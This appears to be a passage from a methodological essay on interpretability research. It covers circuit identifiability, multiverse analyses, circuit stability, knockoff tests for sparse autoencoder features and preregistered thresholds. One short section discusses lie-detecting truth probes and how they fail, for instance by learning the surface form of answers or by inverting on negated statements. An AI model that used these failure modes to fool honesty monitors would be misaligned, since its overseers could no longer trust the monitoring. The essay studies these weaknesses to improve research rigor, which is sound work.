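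Several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, and random baselines don't solve this problem. *The Dead Salmons* gives a small example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two parts $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1, so the output always equals $X$. Setting $B$ to 0 doesn't change the output, so $A$ alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, but so are $B$ alone and the two together. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$.

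A different kind of test distinguishes between the explanations. If the researcher forces $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only $B$ mattered. The same test on $B$ rules out the explanation that only $A$ matters, so only the explanation with both parts remains.

If at least one candidate explanation answers every question about the network exactly, dropping questions can only let competing explanations back in. A researcher who rescues a circuit by testing it on fewer prompts or with fewer interventions therefore makes it easier for competing circuits to pass too. Correcting for multiple testing doesn't help, because the competing circuits don't pass by chance.

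### What a truth probe detects

A claim that passes without narrowing can still be about the wrong thing. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on 12 facts to detect lies about geography in a small model. The probe then separated lies from honest answers about science and history perfectly (AUC 1.0). But *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the answers. If so, it would do just as well on ten more subjects, as long as the lies had the same form.

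The choice of layer also matters. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple factual statements and found near-perfect scores from the fourth layer onward. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A researcher whose claim failed at layer 6 could save it by excluding sentences with "not" or by moving to a later layer. Moving to a later layer keeps the claim's scope, but the result needs a correction if the researcher tried many layers on the same statements.

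A claim can also be narrowed too far. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task often failed on others, and took this as evidence against a universal signal for truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found such failures. For example, probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not work on five other types of truth. But a single probe trained on all the types did well on every one. A general signal can therefore exist even when probes trained on narrow data miss it, much as Beta's retreat to convex solids left out solids that obeyed Euler's formula. However, good scores alone can't rule out that the probe combines several separate signals.

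### One model, one task and 15,840 analyses

European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts who studied the same model with the same tool would file the same explanation. Mahale used GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task, the one with Mary and John.

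Mahale registered a plan to try every combination of options from published work for seven choices, including the method for scoring connections, the ablation, the metric and the threshold. One scoring method crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program then wrote a short statement of each circuit's size and whether it lies mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers.

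Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The highest possible figure with nine statements was about 89%. The two most common statements contradicted each other. 41% of the analyses placed the behavior in a large circuit in the early layers, and 28% placed it in a small one in the late layers. Mahale had proposed filing a statement only if at least 80% of analyses produce it.

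| Comparison | Pairs of analyses that disagree |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| All analyses that use the same metric | 59.4% |
| All analyses, ignoring what they say about size | 57.3% |
| Circuits of the same size, ignoring what they say about size | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, ignoring what they say about size | 38.2% |

The last two rows show that the circuits are steadier than random ones, so circuit discovery does find something real. But the 27.1% figure overstates how steady most useful circuits are, because more than a third of the 7,561 circuits had 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and circuits that large all gave the same statement. At each size up to 2,000 connections, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed.

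Ignoring size, 48% of the analyses favored the early layers and 44% the late layers. This near-even split is the most worrying result for someone narrowing a claim, because a researcher whose claim about early layers fails under one setup has a good chance of finding another respectable setup in which it passes. Like the m-value, Mahale's figures measure how much a result depends on the analysis, not whether it is true.

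The 73.2% also depends on which analyses passed the threshold. The threshold excluded almost none of one metric's combinations but 78% of another's, so a single metric supplied 52% of the results. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a repeat on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

### Different circuits for the same mechanism

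If a network can compute the same answer in several ways, two analysts could find different circuits and both be right. Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence of this in a copying task, where a model sees a sequence like A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must predict D. They built the sequences from rarer or more common words and extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

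In the largest model, the circuits for rare and common words looked different, but most of the difference came from noise in the extraction. Pairs of circuits from different frequency ranges overlapped by 37% on average, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, while two circuits from the same range overlapped by only 38%. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

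Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections shared by all the conditions and added those found only for one frequency range. The added connections helped 81% to 97% as much on the other ranges as on that one, depending on the model, whereas specialized connections would have helped mainly on that one. The method could also detect a real difference, since it found both different circuits and different behavior in small models that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules.

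Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable in this way. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, about what chance would produce given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

This reply is weak because a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size chose the right name about 51% of the time, which is close to chance. Two circuits that can't do the task will succeed on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, compared circuits that kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. The largest of Mahale's circuits did reach 95%, and their kappa was still below 0.05, but they made so few errors that the low kappa is little evidence that they work differently.

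Claims about which connections or layers perform a task depend heavily on the analysis, but claims about what the network computes may hold across many circuits. A researcher whose circuit doesn't reappear under a different analysis could drop the claim about location and keep the claim about computation, provided the circuits actually perform the task and each passes tests on the others' inputs.

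### Treating a circuit as an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend treating a circuit as an estimate from a sample and reporting how much it would vary. Even when they calculated a connection's effect exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. The quick approximations that most researchers use were noisier. Because a cut-off on these scores determines which connections are included, small differences in the scores can produce different circuits.

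To measure the variation, they drew 100 new samples from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and used each one to extract a circuit. The circuits overlapped by 56% on average, compared with 79% for newly generated prompts and 80% for paraphrased ones.

Changing the method could have a larger effect than changing the prompts. In one task, a Llama model had to complete a year with a later one. Two setups produced circuits that differed from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so they looked equally good. The circuits had 28 and 10 connections and shared only 3.

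Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap between resampled circuits is above 80%. This would stop researchers from presenting a circuit found by chance as the mechanism. But it could also lead them to reject a correct claim about the computation, because several versions of a circuit can do the same job, as the copying circuits show. High overlap doesn't prove a claim either, since the same mistake can recur each time the analysis is run.

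### Searching thousands of features

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. One autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model, has 32,768 features. If none of them were related to sentiment, a researcher who tested each one at the 5% level would still find about 1,600 that seemed to be.

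Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate of such a search with knockoffs, which are fake features that serve as a comparison:

1. Pick the 512 most active features, without looking at the sentiment labels.
2. Give each feature a fake twin that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no extra information about the labels.
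3. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from the real and fake features together.
4. Score each real feature by the size of its weight minus the size of its twin's weight.

A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it, because the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its twin. The number of features that score $-t$ or less therefore gives an estimate of how many useless ones score $t$ or more. The method picks the lowest cut-off $t$ for which

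$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features scoring } -t \text{ or less}}{\text{number of features scoring } t \text{ or more}} \le 0.10$$

With 4,096 sentences from film reviews, 129 features passed at a cut-off of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or less.

Enkhbayar infers that about 75% of the 512 features carry no relevant signal, but a feature may fail this test just because there is too little evidence for it. The 10% guarantee is also uncertain because it requires the fakes to behave like the real features. Enkhbayar drew the fakes from a normal distribution, but sparse features are often inactive, and one of the top ten was active on only 5% of the sentences. Enkhbayar also acknowledges that a feature can be associated with sentiment without affecting what the model does.

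Knockoffs account for choosing among the 512 features after seeing the results. They don't cover a researcher who finds nothing for sentiment and then tries sarcasm, politeness and anger until one passes. Accounting for those extra attempts requires a method such as DISCO, which counts each new hypothesis.

### A bar that the claim could not miss

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set numerical thresholds, before the analysis, for an explanation of a tiny model that tracks whether brackets match. The model has about 104,000 parameters. Setting the thresholds in advance was meant to prevent a failed claim from being narrowed without acknowledgment. McCann argues that a claim that misses such a threshold "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

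| What the bar required | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs differ from the correct algorithm's by less than 0.0001 | 0.000174, a near miss |
| The explanation's weights match the model's | Exact match |
| Predicted effects of altering parts of the model correlate above 0.99 with the measured effects | 0.9996 |
| Predicted effects of removing parts correlate above 0.99 with the measured effects | 0.9997 |

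McCann reported the near miss as a miss and did not relax the criterion. The three passes are less impressive, because the weights match only as a result of the explanation being a labeled copy of the trained model. The original plan called for a hand-written program instead.

The correlations came from changing the predictor. The planned predictor, attribution patching, estimates a part's effect from how steeply the output changes at a single point. Across five trained models, its predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann replaced it with integrated gradients, which adds up the changes along the whole path between the normal and altered signals. This sum is mathematically guaranteed to equal the measured effect, apart from small rounding errors. The correlation would have been close to 1 however bad the explanation was, so the new test has no severity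 in Mayo's sense.

McCann discloses all this, labels the three passes "trivial" and tells readers not to count them as evidence that the explanation is right. A careful reader can therefore work out that the explanation has not passed any meaningful test on the model it describes. Without the disclosure, the table would have appeared to show three successes and a near miss.

Disclosing the changes does not make up for the missing test, though. Replacing the first predictor was reasonable, because it failed for a known technical reason that had little to do with the explanation, but the replacement also needed to be capable of failing. The disclosures are also scattered, so readers have to compile the list of changes themselves. McCann calls a change in the training method the project's one deviation from the plan, yet elsewhere reports changing the predictor, the form of the explanation and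 the number of test samples.

McCann applied the explanation to four other models, trained on the same task from different starting points. Its predictions about their parts correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, well short of 0.99. This failure led to the hypothesis that separately trained models compute the same function but with their internal coordinates rotated.

McCann then tested the new hypothesis on nine copies of Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy mostly failed on the others, often reconstructing their activations worse than a constant average would. After a single rotation, it recovered 85% to 99% of the variation. This supports the hypothesis much better than the original passes did, because McCann had not used these models to form it and its prediction could have failed on them. But even after rotation, the other models missed the original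 threshold for matching weights by a factor of more than 250.

### New prompts and new models

Interpretability researchers can often generate thousands of new prompts with little effort. A researcher who narrows a circuit claim to prompts that name Mary first can therefore test the narrower claim on fresh data the same afternoon, with an error budget that accounts for the earlier failures. In this respect, narrowing is easier to do well in interpretability than in medicine.

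Testing on new prompts guards only against luck in the choice of prompts. In Mahale's study, comparing only analyses that used the same sample of prompts reduced disagreement from 73.2% to 73.1%, while comparing only those that used the same metric reduced it to 59.4%. A researcher who registers a narrowed claim should therefore also register the ablation, the metric and the threshold, and report the results under the main alternatives.

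Testing on new prompts also can't show whether a claim holds in other models. That doesn't matter for a probe that monitors only one model, but for a claim about language models in general, even a million prompts to one model give a sample of one. If a claim holds in the only model tested, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of similar models in which it holds is 5%. If it holds in all nine of nine separately trained models, the bound rises to 72%. Researchers can get nine separately trained versions of Pythia-70M for free, but developers rarely train their largest models more than once.
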